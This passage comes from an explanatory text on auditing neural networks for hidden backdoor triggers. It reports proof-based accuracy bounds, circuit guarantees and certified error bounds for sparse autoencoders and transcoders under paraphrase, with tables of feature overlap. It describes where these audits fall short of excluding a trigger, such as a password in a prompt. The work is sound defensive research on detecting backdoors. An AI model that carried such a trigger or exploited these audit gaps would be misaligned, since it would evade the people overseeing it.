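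Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds on accuracy. Proof length is therefore a demanding test of an explanation, because the proof must also account for whatever the explanation leaves out. The main obstacle was many small errors with no apparent structure. They mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to assume the worst case, in which they all reduce accuracy together.

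These proofs cover every input, including any trigger absent from the test data. But they bound the model's accuracy, and a bound of 99% allows 168,000 wrong answers among 16.8 million inputs. To exclude a single trigger, the bound would have to exceed 99.99999%.

Hadad and colleagues proved that some circuits match the full image network throughout a region around a picture. They also offer a guarantee that the circuit still agrees with the full network when the components outside it take any values in a continuous range, not just values from sampled inputs. Their algorithms can also guarantee that a circuit is minimal, in several senses.

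Under these guarantees, any input in the region that makes the full network misbehave also makes the circuit misbehave. The auditor can therefore look for a trigger in the smaller circuit without risk of missing it, but only within that region. The guarantees don't by themselves exclude a trigger.

### Replacement networks under paraphrase

A further problem with language models is that auditors often read the features of an interpretable replacement network, which imitates part of the model, instead of the model's own components. For example, a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream, and a transcoder imitates an MLP block. An audit that relies on these features is limited by how accurately the replacement imitates the model.

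Ladner and Althoff tested how stable the features are when a sentence's wording changes. They studied five models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters and used three kinds of paraphrase. A minor paraphrase replaces a single word with a synonym, a medium one replaces every content word before the word under study, and a major one has a language model rewrite the sentence. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after paraphrasing, and measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. The table gives the overlap for the layer where it was lowest.

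| Model and replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.27 means that about eight or nine of the 20 features remain, and 0.05 means that about two do. In one Gemma 2 2B example, four of the eight strongest features on the word "culture" were about biology when the sentence asked how to culture a sample. A search within the box of states around a one-word synonym change found a state in which all four had dropped out of the top eight.

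These figures overstate the effect of paraphrasing, though. Ladner and Althoff ran the paraphrases, recorded the range of each activation coordinate, and searched the resulting box for the worst point. As with partial swaps, the box contains combinations of values that none of the sentences produced, so the worst point may not come from any real sentence. The figures also partly reflect changes in the model's own output. Minor paraphrases changed GPT-2's next-word prediction 21% of the time, and a faithful imitation should change its prediction in those cases too.

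The main contribution is a proven bound on the imitation error. For each box, a verifier finds a δ such that, everywhere in the box, each coordinate of the replacement network's output is within δ of the model's. For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the typical certified bound was below 1, about as large as the changes that paraphrasing causes in the model itself. Both the bounds and the largest errors found by direct search rose sharply in later layers, so loose bounds aren't the only cause of the increase.

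Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the range of errors possible within each box. This verification-aware training reduced the certified bound by about 90% and cut the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but it also reduced accuracy somewhat on the original sentences. Still, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the box.

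The size of the region strongly affects the result. In a separate experiment, Ladner and Althoff used boxes extending equally in every direction around an activation. The table gives the median certified error at layer 6.

| Distance from the center of the box | Original autoencoder | After verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

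Training helped except on the smallest boxes, but at a distance of 0.5 neither bound is useful. A proof that rules out an unknown password in a prompt would have to cover every possible token at several positions, a far larger region than a set of synonyms.

The proofs also depend on sampled inputs, because each box comes from the activations of paraphrases the researchers ran. A proof about all paraphrases would have to start from the set of possible sentences and propagate it through every attention layer and MLP block. Verifiers can do this in principle, but the sets soon become too large to be informative. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block separately, then checking that everything one block can output lies within the box assumed for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the current boxes are about five times too small for this.

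The method can't yet rule out any trigger in a language model, even a model as small as GPT-2. Its certificates bound the error of a replacement network that imitates one layer, for inputs near one sentence. Ladner and Althoff add that even a faithful replacement network may have no feature for an unsafe behavior, in which case an auditor who reads its features would miss that behavior.
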